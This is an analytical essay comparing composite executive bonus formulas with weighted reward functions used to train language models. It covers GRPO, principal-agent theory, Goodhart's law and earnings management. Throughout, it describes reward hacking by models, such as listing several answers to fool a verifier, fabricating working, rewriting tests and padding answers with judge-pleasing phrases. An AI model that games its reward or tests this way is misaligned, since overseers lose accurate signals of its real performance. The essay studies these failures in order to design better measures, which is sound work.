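# Composite performance formulas and how optimizers learn to game them

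## What are performance formulas, and what counts as gaming one?

A composite performance formula combines several measures into one number on which pay or training depends. Company boards use such formulas to set executives' annual bonuses. AI developers use them to train language models and call the resulting number a reward. In both settings, the formula approximates the designer's true objective, such as a sound company or a useful model, which no one can measure directly.

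Take a chief executive whose bonus depends on earnings, revenue and customer satisfaction. Take also a language model that answers research questions with the help of a search engine, and that earns reward for correctness and format and loses some for cost. With weights invented for illustration, the two formulas are:

$$S_{\text{bonus}} = 0.5\,m_{\text{earnings}} + 0.3\,m_{\text{revenue}} + 0.2\,m_{\text{satisfaction}}$$

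$$S_{\text{training}} = 1.0\,m_{\text{correct}} + 0.2\,m_{\text{format}} - 0.05\,m_{\text{searches}}$$

Both are instances of a weighted sum:

$$S = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_n m_n$$

Here $n$ is the number of measures, $m_k$ is the score on measure $k$, $w_k$ is the weight the designer gives that measure (negative if the measure is penalized), and $S$ is the composite score. In the bonus formula, a score of 1 on any measure means performance was on target, and $S = 1$ pays the target bonus. In the training formula, $m_{\text{correct}}$ and $m_{\text{format}}$ are each 1 or 0, and $m_{\text{searches}}$ is the number of searches the model ran. A correct, properly formatted answer that took two searches scores 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.

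Additive aggregation scores each measure separately and then sums the scores. This allows offsetting, where points from one measure make up for failure on another. An executive who scores 1.2 on earnings, 1.0 on revenue and 0.6 on customer satisfaction, weighted at 50%, 30% and 20%, ends at 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.12 = 1.02, slightly above target. Joint aggregation instead makes the credit for one measure depend on the others, for example by paying nothing for revenue unless customers are satisfied.

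Real formulas look much like these. *Beating the Target* (Kim and Yang, 2010) collected the annual bonus plans of chief executives at S&P 500 companies for the first three years after US regulators required firms to disclose them, at the end of 2006. The median firm used two quantitative measures and one qualitative one, and the most common measures were earnings per share, revenue, operating income, net income and free cash flow. The paper also describes the older case of Richard Grasso, the former chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, whose bonus formula gave quantitative factors a weight of 65% and qualitative ones 35%. Over more than eight years, the exchange beat the quantitative targets by an average of 27% and the qualitative ones, which Grasso generally judged himself, by 53%.

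*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models. One model's reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. For its successor, the company added a term for the share of words in the intended language, because the first model had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The new term made the output easier to read but slightly lowered performance, a trade-off that weighted sums are designed to allow. Penalties for resource use appear mostly in the training of models that use tools. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models trained to search and synthesize, found that most projects reward both a correct final answer and proper format, and that some also penalize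 web searches.

### From results to pay

A payout schedule is the curve that links a company's measured performance to an executive's bonus. In the usual schedule Kim and Yang describe, the plan pays nothing below a threshold, a minimum bonus at the threshold, and the target bonus at the target. The payout stops rising once performance reaches a top level, called the stretch goal.

Suppose the earnings measure has a threshold of $1.80 per share, a target of $2.00 and a cap at $2.20, and that these results score 0.5, 1 and 2. If earnings carry half the weight in a target bonus of $1 million, moving from $1.79 to $1.80 adds $250,000 to the bonus, while moving from $2.20 to $2.21 adds nothing. In over 60% of the plans for which Kim and Yang could calculate slopes, pay also rose faster above the target than below it. The accounting scholar Paul Healy's 1985 model of bonus-driven accounting choices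 starts from such schedules. They matter in practice because results often land on the flat parts. In Kim and Yang's data, about 26% of firms missed the threshold for earnings per share and about 22% exceeded the stretch goal, so for nearly half of the firms a marginal cent of earnings didn't change that part of the bonus.

An executive can act on a schedule like this only if the measured result can be adjusted, as reported profit can. Under accrual accounting, a company records a sale when it delivers the goods and an expense when it uses up the resource, regardless of when cash changes hands. Accruals are the adjustments that make up the difference between profit and operating cash flow. They require estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, how long a machine will last, and how many products will come back under warranty. *Accruals and long-term nonfinancial assets and liabilities*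 (2024) describes accruals as the joint product of a firm's economic circumstances and its accountants' interpretation of those circumstances, and says the interpretation can contain intentional or unintentional errors. Discretionary accruals are the part of profit that comes from managers' accounting judgments rather than from cash flow or routine adjustments.

The effect of most of these judgments on profit reverses later. Say a company sells $100 million of goods on credit in December, and its honest estimate is that customers will never pay $4 million of it. If the managers book only $2 million of expected losses, this year's profit is $2 million higher. When the customers default as expected next year, the company has to record the other $2 million, which lowers that year's profit. Total profit over the two years is unchanged. *Detecting Earnings Management* (Dechow, Hutton and colleagues,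 2012) treats this as an inherent property of accrual accounting, in that whatever managers add through accruals in one period must reverse in another. The paper uses this property to detect earnings management, and reports that statistical tests that take reversals into account have around 40% more power. A bad-debt estimate usually reverses within a year or so, while an optimistic estimate of a factory's life can take a decade.

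### From scores to a trained model

Models get their rewards through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The model under training, called the policy, assigns a probability to every answer it might give to a question. It produces some answers, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Repeating this over many thousands of questions can change the model's behavior a great deal without anyone showing it what a good answer looks like.

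The scorer can be a verifier or a judge. A verifier is a program that checks something definite, such as whether a numerical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. A judge, usually another language model, scores qualities that no simple program can check. It often uses a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. For a medical question, the rubric might give five points for naming a dangerous drug interaction, three for advising the patient to call a doctor and one for plain language. The judge decides which criteria are met and their points are added up, so a rubric is another weighted sum, sometimes with dozens of terms.

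*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a verifier is objective but narrow, since it checks only the final answer, not how the model reached it, while a judge passes on its own blind spots and biases. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek kept learned scorers out of the reward for reasoning tasks after observing that models exploit them during large-scale training. They used a preference-based scorer for general questions, but only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 training steps.

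The training method in most of this work is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model produces a group of answers (16 in DeepSeek's case), and each answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}(S_1, \dots, S_G)}{\text{std}(S_1, \dots, S_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group and $S_i$ is the composite score of answer $i$. Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest.

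Only the total $S_i$ enters this calculation. Under the training formula above, a correct answer in the wrong format with no searches scores 1.0, and so does a correct answer in the right format with four searches. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO cannot distinguish such answers, because equal totals give equal advantages whatever mix of measures produced them. Dividing by the standard deviation loses more information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of two answers scored on two yes-or-no measures. If one answer scores 0 in total, the other gets an advantage of about 0.71 whether it satisfied one measure or both. *GDPO* instead normalizes each measure separately before adding them, which preserves more of the differences between answers.

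### Gaming, honest improvement and fraud

Gaming a formula means raising its score in ways that do not serve the true objective or that harm it. AI researchers also call this specification gaming or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over instead of stacking it.

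A high score by itself is weak evidence of gaming, because honest improvement also raises the score. Even in Grasso's case, Kim and Yang concede that the exchange may really have performed that well against properly set targets, though they think it unlikely. A surprising strategy is also weak evidence, since Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo astonished experts and was simply good play. Krakovna and colleagues place that move on the same spectrum as the flipped block and say there is no objective way to tell welcome novelty from gaming. The two differ in their effect on the true objective, and judging that effect requires information from outside the formula.

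Accountants draw their lines somewhat differently, and their nearest term for gaming is earnings management. Paul Healy and James Wahlen gave the standard definition in 1999, which Anderson quotes in a summary of their review. It covers managers who use judgment in reporting, or in structuring transactions, either to mislead stakeholders about performance or to influence the outcome of contracts that depend on accounting numbers, such as bonus plans. The encyclopedia entry *Earnings Management* reports that, for the accounting scholars Patricia Dechow and Douglas Skinner, both earnings management and fraud involve an intent to misrepresent performance, but only fraud violates accounting standards. In the bad-debt example, choosing the optimistic end of a defensible range would be earnings management, while inventing the customers would be fraud.

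The AI literature has no such rulebook. Wang and colleagues count both a model that rewrites its own tests and one that merely pads its answers as reward hackers, although the first looks closer to forging the accounts. The AI definition also doesn't require intent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, defines reward hacking as what happens when optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. This definition is more useful for comparing executives with models because we can apply it without judging what a model intends. However, it requires a baseline for deciding what counts as poor performance.

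*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving under which the formula and the true objective tend to rise together. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the formula leaves the true objective lower than the base policy would. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The formula rewards average speed, and the true objective is short total commuting time. Under typical human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The optimized cars learned to block the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps stood still. The true score fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000.

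### Reduced or redirected

The obvious fix for a gamed formula is to add another measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) suggests that a combination of rewards may be harder to hack than a single one, but warns that some bad behaviors could affect all the rewards at once. An added measure reduces gaming if the total loss to the true objective falls, but redirects it if the loss persists through another route.

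Telling these apart requires a held-out measure, which is a measure of quality that the designer keeps out of the formula. Suppose the question-answering model formats every answer properly and runs two searches for each, and the verifier at first accepts 60% of the answers. The average composite score is 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.70. As the held-out measure, experts read a sample of the answers in full and count a question as solved only if sound reasoning leads to a single right answer. They also find that 60% are solved. Training then raises the verifier's acceptance rate to 70% and the composite score to 0.80. The table gives four hypothetical ways this could happen.

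| How the score reached 0.80 | Held-out share solved | Loss against honest improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves more questions | 0.70 | 0 |
| The model lists several answers, and the verifier accepts any match | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| After a penalty for listing: the model mostly solves questions | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| After a penalty for listing: the model guesses one answer and fabricates the working | 0.56 | 0.14 |

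The score rises by 0.10 in every row, for a good reason in the top row and a bad one in the next. In the remaining two rows, the penalty stops the model from listing answers, so a designer who tracked only that habit would conclude that the penalty worked in both. The held-out measure shows that it reduced gaming in one row but only redirected it in the other, where nearly all of the loss remains. A mixed result is also possible. For example, a held-out share of 0.62 would mean that the penalty removed about half of the loss. In practice nobody knows what honest improvement would have achieved, but designers don't need to know that to judge the penalty. They can compare the held-out measure under the old and new formulas, using the same starting model and the same amount of training.

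This test is stricter than the baseline of Laidlaw and colleagues. A model that reached 0.62 by gaming would still be above its starting point of 0.60, so their definition would not count this as hacking, even though honest improvement gave a result 0.08 higher. Bonuses need the stricter test because a capable executive can shift profit between years and still leave the company better off than before.

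For a company, one possible held-out measure is the cash it collects over the following years, since accruals can bring profit forward but can't add to that cash. This measure would expose the optimistic bad-debt estimate. It would be slower to expose an executive who stopped shifting accruals and cut research spending instead, because the cut saves cash at first and reduces it only much later. A held-out measure is also an approximation, and it stays informative only while nobody optimizes it. In their experiment with a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large learned scorer as the true objective and trained the model on a smaller one. They did not train on the large scorer for comparison because they had found that, with enough optimization, the model could hack that one too.

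## What does theory predict when measures are added together?

Economists analyze pay formulas with principal-agent models, in which a principal (a company board, say) pays an agent (a chief executive) whose actions it cannot fully observe. In the early models, the agent decided only how hard to work at a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gave the agent several tasks. Pay then motivates effort and also shifts the agent's attention between tasks. Much of the theory of composite formulas, including recent attempts to apply it to AI, starts from this model.

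### When one task goes unmeasured

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent chooses an amount of effort for each task, at a private cost. The efforts benefit the principal, who may have no way to measure that benefit. What the principal can see is a set of noisy measures, and the wage is a fixed sum plus a rate for each of them:

$$\text{wage} = b + \alpha_1 x_1 + \dots + \alpha_n x_n$$

Here $x_k$ is the result on measure $k$, $\alpha_k$ is the rate paid for it and $b$ is a fixed payment. This is the weighted sum from the bonus formula in different notation, plus $b$. The agent adds effort to each task until the pay for a little more would only just compensate for the extra effort, and the principal sets the rates with that response in mind.

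Their main example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents of the idea argued that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the simplest version of the problem, the tests measure basic skills without error and nothing measures higher-order thinking. The best rate for test results is then:

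$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. $C_{12}$ and $C_{22}$ are the amounts by which more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively, raises the marginal cost of teaching thinking. If the two tasks don't compete for the teacher's energy, $C_{12}$ is zero and the school should pay the full value of basic skills. If both values are 1 and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.8, the best rate drops to 0.2. If $B_2C_{12}/C_{22}$ exceeds $B_1$, the school should pay no bonus for basic skills, even if they are valuable and perfectly measured. If the tasks make each other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best rate rises.

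Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a flat wage can be best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. For example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The proof assumes that the job is worthless without some of that care, and that the contractor enjoys working up to a point and, for a fixed fee, will spend those hours however the homeowner prefers. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then leads the contractor to spend every hour on speed, because an hour of care is just as tiring and earns no bonus. This extreme result depends on the strong assumption that hours on different tasks are perfect substitutes. More generally, incentives for one task should weaken as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure.

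Contracts in the fast-food industry fit this. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while the managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference by ownership. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-run value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas an employed manager with a strong sales bonus would have a reason to run it down.

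Most gaming in bonus plans differs from this kind of neglect. An executive who shifts profit between years may not be neglecting any valuable task, but the shifting itself creates no value. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their model can include such actions and mention the manipulation of accounting figures. If the manipulation wastes resources, the principal should weaken the incentive until weakening it further would lose more in genuine work than it saved in waste. Holmstrom and Milgrom do not work out what happens when the principal adds a second measure instead.

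### Which way the measures point

The economist George Baker (1992, 2002) and the accounting scholars Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) studied this question by comparing two lists. One gives the value of each action to the principal, and the other gives the amount each action adds to the agent's score. Distortion is the mismatch between the two lists.

Suppose an executive can do real work, shift profit into the current year, or time disclosures to suit the bonus. Each unit of real work creates one unit of value, and the other two activities create none. Each kind of effort costs half its square, so the first bit costs almost nothing and every further bit costs more. Measure A (perhaps reported earnings) rises by one for each unit of real work or profit shifting. Measure B (perhaps the share price on a fixed date) rises by one for each unit of real work or disclosure timing.

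With these costs, the marginal cost of an action equals the amount done, so the executive does each action in an amount equal to what one unit of it earns. If A alone counts, with a weight of 1, the executive does one unit of work and one unit of shifting. The shifting costs ½ × 1² = 0.5 and produces nothing. The company bears this cost, because total pay has to compensate the executive for all effort, useful or not.

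If A and B now each get a weight of one half, a unit of work still earns 1, half through each measure, so real work stays at one unit. A unit of shifting or timing earns only one half, so the executive does half a unit of each, at a total cost of ½ × (½)² + ½ × (½)² = 0.25. Adding the second measure halves the waste, but half of what remains now comes from disclosure timing, which the executive did not manipulate before.

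| Formula | Real work | Shifting | Timing | Effort cost wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, weight 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A and B, weight ½ each | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0.25 |
| A and a version of B that rewards shifting instead of timing, weight ½ each | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The bottom row shows why the choice of B matters. If B shares A's weakness, shifting one unit earns one half from each measure, so adding B does not help.

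A total weight of 1 is not the best choice once gaming is possible, and a careful board would lower it. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows how much value remains at the best total weight when the agent doesn't mind risk. Call the value of action $j$ to the principal $v_j$, and the amount it adds to the score $p_j$. The share of the ideal surplus that the principal can reach is:

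$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{\left(\sum_j v_j p_j\right)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2 \,\sum_j p_j^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists, drawn as arrows. Baker had proposed the cosine itself as an index of how well a measure fits the objective. In the example, the value arrow is (1, 0, 0) and measure A is (1, 1, 0), which gives an angle of 45 degrees and a share of one half. The equal mix of A and B is (1, ½, ½), at about 35 degrees, and reaches two thirds. With $n$ measures, each open to a different exploit, the share is $n/(n+1)$, so ten of them would reach about 91%.

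No weighting of A and B removes the distortion completely, because any weight on A rewards shifting and any weight on B rewards timing. A third measure could remove the rest. Suppose a forensic audit produced a score, C, that rose by one for each unit of shifting or timing and ignored real work. The formula ½A + ½B − ½C would then respond to work alone, and the executive would have no reason to do anything else. In general, extra measures remove distortion only to the extent that some weighting of all the measures points in the same direction as the true objective. The number of measures matters only for this reason, so ten measures that all reward shifting as much as work are no better than one.

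Budde's paper also shows that if the executive dislikes risk, the reachable share is the squared cosine multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the measure becomes noisier. A perfectly aligned but noisy measure can therefore do worse than a distorted but precise one, which helps explain why boards keep using earnings figures they know executives can adjust. The paper also shows that the angle is a reliable guide only when doing one action doesn't make another easier or harder. In Budde's example, a measure equally rewards a valuable action and a worthless one, so the squared cosine predicts a share of one half. If doing one action makes the other easier, the true share is three quarters. If each action makes the other harder to the same degree, Budde's general formula gives a share of one quarter.

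### When exploits are cheap

Waste halves in the example because each further unit of gaming costs more than the last. Suppose instead that each exploit costs a flat 0.1 per unit up to a ceiling of one unit, since an executive can bring forward only so much profit or move only so many announcements. The cost of real work is unchanged. With A alone at weight 1, a unit of shifting earns 1 and costs 0.1, so the executive shifts the full unit. With A and B at one half each, shifting and timing each earn 0.5 per unit and still cost 0.1, so the executive does a full unit of both. Adding the second measure therefore doubles the waste from 0.1 to 0.2.

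Gaming stops only when every weight is below the cost of the exploit. The next table extends both versions of the example to more measures. Each measure has its own exploit, and the weights add up to 1.

| Number of measures | Weight on each | Waste with rising costs | Waste with flat costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
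| 11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0 |

Under flat costs, each added measure makes the gaming worse until there are more than ten, and then all of it stops at once. This happens only if every measure has a separate weakness. If two of eleven measures share a weakness, exploiting it earns 0.18 per unit, which is again more than it costs.

The board could instead keep both measures and cut each weight to just under 0.1. That would stop the gaming, but a unit of real work would earn only about 0.2, so the executive would do correspondingly less of it. The value of the work minus all effort costs would be about 0.18. That net value is 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if the board leaves the weights at one half and tolerates both exploits, and 0.4 if it goes back to A alone. In this version of the example, the company is better off without the second measure.

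Whether each further gain takes more effort or the same effort depends on the exploit. Shifting profit probably becomes harder as the amounts grow, since the accruals reverse later and auditors are more likely to object to large adjustments. A language model that has learned a phrase that its judge scores highly can add it to every answer with a few extra words, so the effort per gain stays closer to constant. When some measures take less effort to raise than others, the rational choice is to pursue the easiest points, whatever the designer hoped the model would work on. Something similar can happen even when every measure is sound. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fixed weighted sum can steer training toward measures that are easier or that give points more often, at the expense of the rest.

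Combining measures works much better if gaming uses up a resource that real work also needs. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) model a student with a fixed number of hours, whose grade combines test and homework scores. Studying raises both scores, cheating on the test raises only the test score, and looking up answers online raises only the homework score.

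Suppose an hour of study adds one point to both the test and homework scores, while an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5 points to just one of them. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating on it earns 1.5 points and an hour of study earns 1. If the test and homework each count for half, an hour of cheating earns only 0.75 points and an hour of study still earns 1, so the student spends every hour studying. In the executive's case, two measures eliminated both forms of cheating only if the board weakened the incentive to work.

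This has a limit too. If an hour of cheating added 2.5 points, a student could replace an hour of study with half an hour of each kind of cheating and gain 1.25 points on both scores instead of 1. No sensible grading scheme could then induce pure study, because cheating would produce better results on everything the teacher sees. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no rule that rewards higher scores can induce the intended effort when such a trade is available, and that some weighted sum can whenever it is not. Within their model, a teacher therefore gains nothing from a rule more complicated than a weighted sum. But finding the right weights requires knowing how strongly each action, including each form of cheating, affects each score.

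In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) apply this model to language models that receive their rewards through prompts. As in the student's case, it is hard to elicit an output spread over many qualities with a single reward. They address this by giving several copies of a language model different rewards and combining the outputs, so the combining happens after the optimization instead of inside the formula.

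### The multitask model applied to AI

Wang and Huang (2026) make the most ambitious claim of this kind in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They argue that reward hacking is a structural result of optimizing any agent under a limited evaluation, so better engineering can reduce it but never eliminate it. Their proof rests on four assumptions that they consider undeniable: quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite. They later add a fifth assumption about tools.

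The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the qualities, and effort on one quality improves that quality alone, with diminishing returns. Its behavior follows partly from the reward and partly from the designer's values, to the extent that earlier training has instilled them. The symbol $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, stands for the share that the reward drives. Let $v_i$ be the true value of quality $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the reward. Wang and Huang's distortion index compares the weight that the agent effectively gives a quality with the weight it deserves:

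$$D_i = \begin{cases} \lambda\,\dfrac{r_i}{v_i} + (1-\lambda) & \text{if the evaluation measures quality } i \\[2mm] 1-\lambda & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Every measured quality has a positive reward weight, so its index is above $1-\lambda$. The unmeasured qualities therefore have the lowest index. Since the budget is fixed, the agent spends less on them than the designer would want and more on something else. If the quality with the lowest index instead received more effort than in the ideal allocation, so would every quality with a higher index, and the total would exceed the budget. The ideal allocation is unique, so any departure from it lowers the true objective.

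In a simple example, three qualities each have a true value of 1, and each equals twice the square root of the effort it receives. The evaluation measures two of them with a reward weight of 1, $\lambda$ is one half, and the agent has 9 units of effort. The ideal split is 3, 3 and 3. The measured qualities have an index of 1 and the unmeasured one has 0.5, so the agent splits its effort 4, 4 and 1. The unmeasured quality loses two thirds of its effort, but the total value falls only from about 10.4 to 10.0, or about 4%. The theorem establishes that there is some loss, but not that it is large.

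With a fixed budget, only the ratios between the reward weights matter, so the index value that separates too much effort from too little depends on the other qualities and need not be 1. Wang and Huang are therefore mistaken when they state that a measured quality receives too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. In the same example, if the two reward weights drop to 0.8, both indices drop to 0.9, yet each measured quality still gets about 3.9 units, well above the ideal 3. The index is still useful for ranking qualities. A designer can estimate the reward weights by testing how a learned scorer's output changes when an answer is changed, ask experts for the true values, and look first at the qualities with the lowest indices.

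How much the proof says about real training depends on assumptions that are less innocent than they look:

- **The budget is fixed.** Any extra effort on a measured quality must come from another one. If each quality had its own separate effort cost, a new reward for accuracy would not draw effort away from the rest.
- **Each effort improves one quality.** In practice, careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, even if the reward covers only accuracy. Wang and Huang accept that this softens the distortion and say it doesn't remove it, but their proof covers only the separate case.
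- **Every quality has positive value.** The model therefore describes the neglect of good things, not exploits that are worthless or harmful. One of their own examples fits poorly here: they present padded answers as overinvestment in length, although the designer in the example prefers short ones.

Wang and Huang's proof also needs a stronger assumption about limited evaluation than their plain statement that evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality. It needs some qualities to receive no reward at all. That will often be true, but it depends on the particular evaluation and doesn't follow from counting dimensions. Suppose the evaluator reports one number, the true weighted value of all the qualities. That number has fewer dimensions than quality does, yet an agent that maximizes it does exactly what the designer wants. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the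 more general point that a single score can rank the answers to a task perfectly, and that trouble arises when information is missing or misvalued and the optimizer can exploit that. Baker's angle describes the problem better because it depends on the score's direction.

Wang and Huang's other main result concerns tools and uses the fifth assumption. An agent with many tools can go wrong in how it uses each tool and in how it combines them, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If a fifth of all pairs matter, ten tools give 19 things to check and a hundred give 1,090. A developer who adds one check per tool would see coverage fall from 53% to 9%. The arithmetic is sound, and it suggests that adding measures one at a time may not keep up with a more capable agent. The further claim that the harm must grow as coverage shrinks is less secure. The earlier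 theorem doesn't show that the loss rises with the share of unmeasured qualities, and many of the new pairs may hardly matter. Wang and Huang propose testing this directly by giving the same model more tools and tracking the qualities that the evaluation leaves out, but they leave that experiment to future work.

### Averaging measures with separate errors

The models so far describe an agent that chooses its actions knowing what each one earns. Another branch of theory treats the gap between the measure and the true goal as random error, and studies what happens when someone selects the options with the highest scores. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as the true goal plus an error, and shows that the law's severity depends mainly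 on how common extreme errors are.

If the goal and the error both follow a normal bell curve, selecting for a high score keeps improving the goal, although the measure gradually becomes less informative among the top candidates. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, selecting harder can make the goal worse. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, the goal is limited to a fixed range and the error is heavy-tailed. As selection tightens, the average goal among the chosen options first rises and then falls back to what a random pick would give. This happens because the highest scores eventually come from enormous errors, which carry no information about quality.

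El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that averaging several measures could help, and offer this as a direction for research without a proof. If $n$ measures have independent errors of the same typical size $\varepsilon$, the errors partly cancel and the average has an error of:

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}}$$

They compare this to judging a student by several exams or a scientific paper by several reviewers, because fooling one evaluator may be easy but fooling all of them at once is harder. They add that picking one measure at random each time might work similarly.

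Suppose errors follow a bell curve and are half as large as the typical spread in the goal. For each additional point of selected score, the goal then improves by 0.8 points on average. Averaging four such measures halves the typical error and raises the improvement to 0.94 points. In the worked example with rising costs, using more measures with separate weaknesses also brought the score closer to the objective.

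Shared errors put a floor under the improvement. Suppose the errors of any two measures have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all the judges are language models that prefer confident prose. The variance of the average (the square of its typical error) is then:

$$\varepsilon^2\left(0.5 + \frac{0.5}{n}\right)$$

However many measures the designer adds, the variance of their average never falls below half the variance of a single measure. So an unlimited number of these measures is no better than two with independent errors. If the errors have a correlation of 1, as when measure B shares A's weakness, averaging doesn't reduce the variance.

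Averaging also fails when errors are heavy-tailed, even if they are fully independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the average is as heavy-tailed as the heaviest-tailed measure in it. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls in proportion to $1/x^3$. The average of four measures can be too high by $x$ because just one of them is too high by $4x$. Each measure has 1/64 of the original chance of such an error, and there are four measures, so extreme errors in the average are about 16 times rarer. But they remain the most likely explanation for an extreme score, so selecting about 16 times more strictly brings the problem back. Capping each score helps, because an error in one of the four measures can then move the average by no more than a quarter of the scale. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also mention statistical methods that are less sensitive to a single extreme value than the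 average is.

Their main theorems also assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. With bell curves the result barely changes, and selecting for the score continues to improve the goal as long as the goal varies more than the error. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low. In that case, stronger selection drives the goal toward its minimum. They list combining several measures as an open problem, so there is still no general theorem on when averaging is enough.

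Optimization can also undo the independence between judges' errors that averaging relies on. A designer would normally check for this independence on ordinary answers, where two judges may rarely make the same mistake. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that an error that is rare before optimization can become common afterward, because the process keeps whatever scores well. An answer that both judges overrate scores higher than one that only one of them overrates. If even a few answers that both overrate turn up in training, optimization will make them more likely, and the judges' errors will begin to coincide.

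## How do executives shift and smooth profits under a bonus formula?

Unlike the weighted sums in the last section, bonus plans rarely reward each additional unit of a measure at the same rate, because they have thresholds and caps. An executive who can choose which year to report profit in can therefore earn a larger bonus without the company earning more.

The model that most later research tests comes from Healy's *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (1984), which appeared in a journal the following year. Its bonus formula is:

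$$B = p \cdot \min\{U',\ \max\{E - L,\ 0\}\}$$

$E$ is reported profit and $L$ is the threshold. $U'$ is the most profit above the threshold that can count, so the cap is $L + U'$. The managers receive a share $p$ of the profit that counts. Standard Oil of California's 1980 plan, for example, set aside 2% of the profit that exceeded 6% of capital. This formula has only one measure, but a composite formula can have a separate threshold and cap for each measure.

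At the end of the year, the manager in Healy's model knows the company's cash flow and the accruals that accounting rules require. The manager then chooses discretionary accruals, which can raise or lower profit by a limited amount. Because accruals reverse, these choices sum to zero over the manager's time at the firm.

### A two-year example

Suppose the threshold is $100 million, the cap is $150 million, $p$ is 2%, and the manager can move up to $15 million of profit between two years. For simplicity, assume the manager knows both years' underlying profit (profit before any shifting) in advance. The table shows the total bonus over the two years, in millions of dollars.

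| Underlying profit, year one then year two | Push 15 into year two | No shifting | Pull 15 into year one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 then 130 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 165 then 130 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 120 then 130 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If underlying profits are $80 million in the first year and $130 million in the second, the manager can't earn a bonus in the first year, because moving $15 million into it would raise its profit only to $95 million, which is still below the threshold. Deferring $15 million from the first year loses no bonus there and earns 2% in the second. Accountants call making a bad year worse in this way "taking a big bath". If profits are $165 million and $130 million, deferring also pays, because the top $15 million of the first year is above the cap and earns nothing there. If profits are $120 million and $130 million, both years stay between the threshold and the cap however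 the manager shifts the $15 million. Each dollar then earns two cents in either year, so shifting doesn't change the total bonus.

Healy nevertheless predicts that managers in the middle range will pull profit forward, because they prefer a certain bonus now to an uncertain one later. This motive is much weaker than the others. If the manager discounts next year's bonus by 10%, pulling $15 million forward gains about $27,000, while deferring it in the other two cases gains $300,000 (about $273,000 after the same discount).

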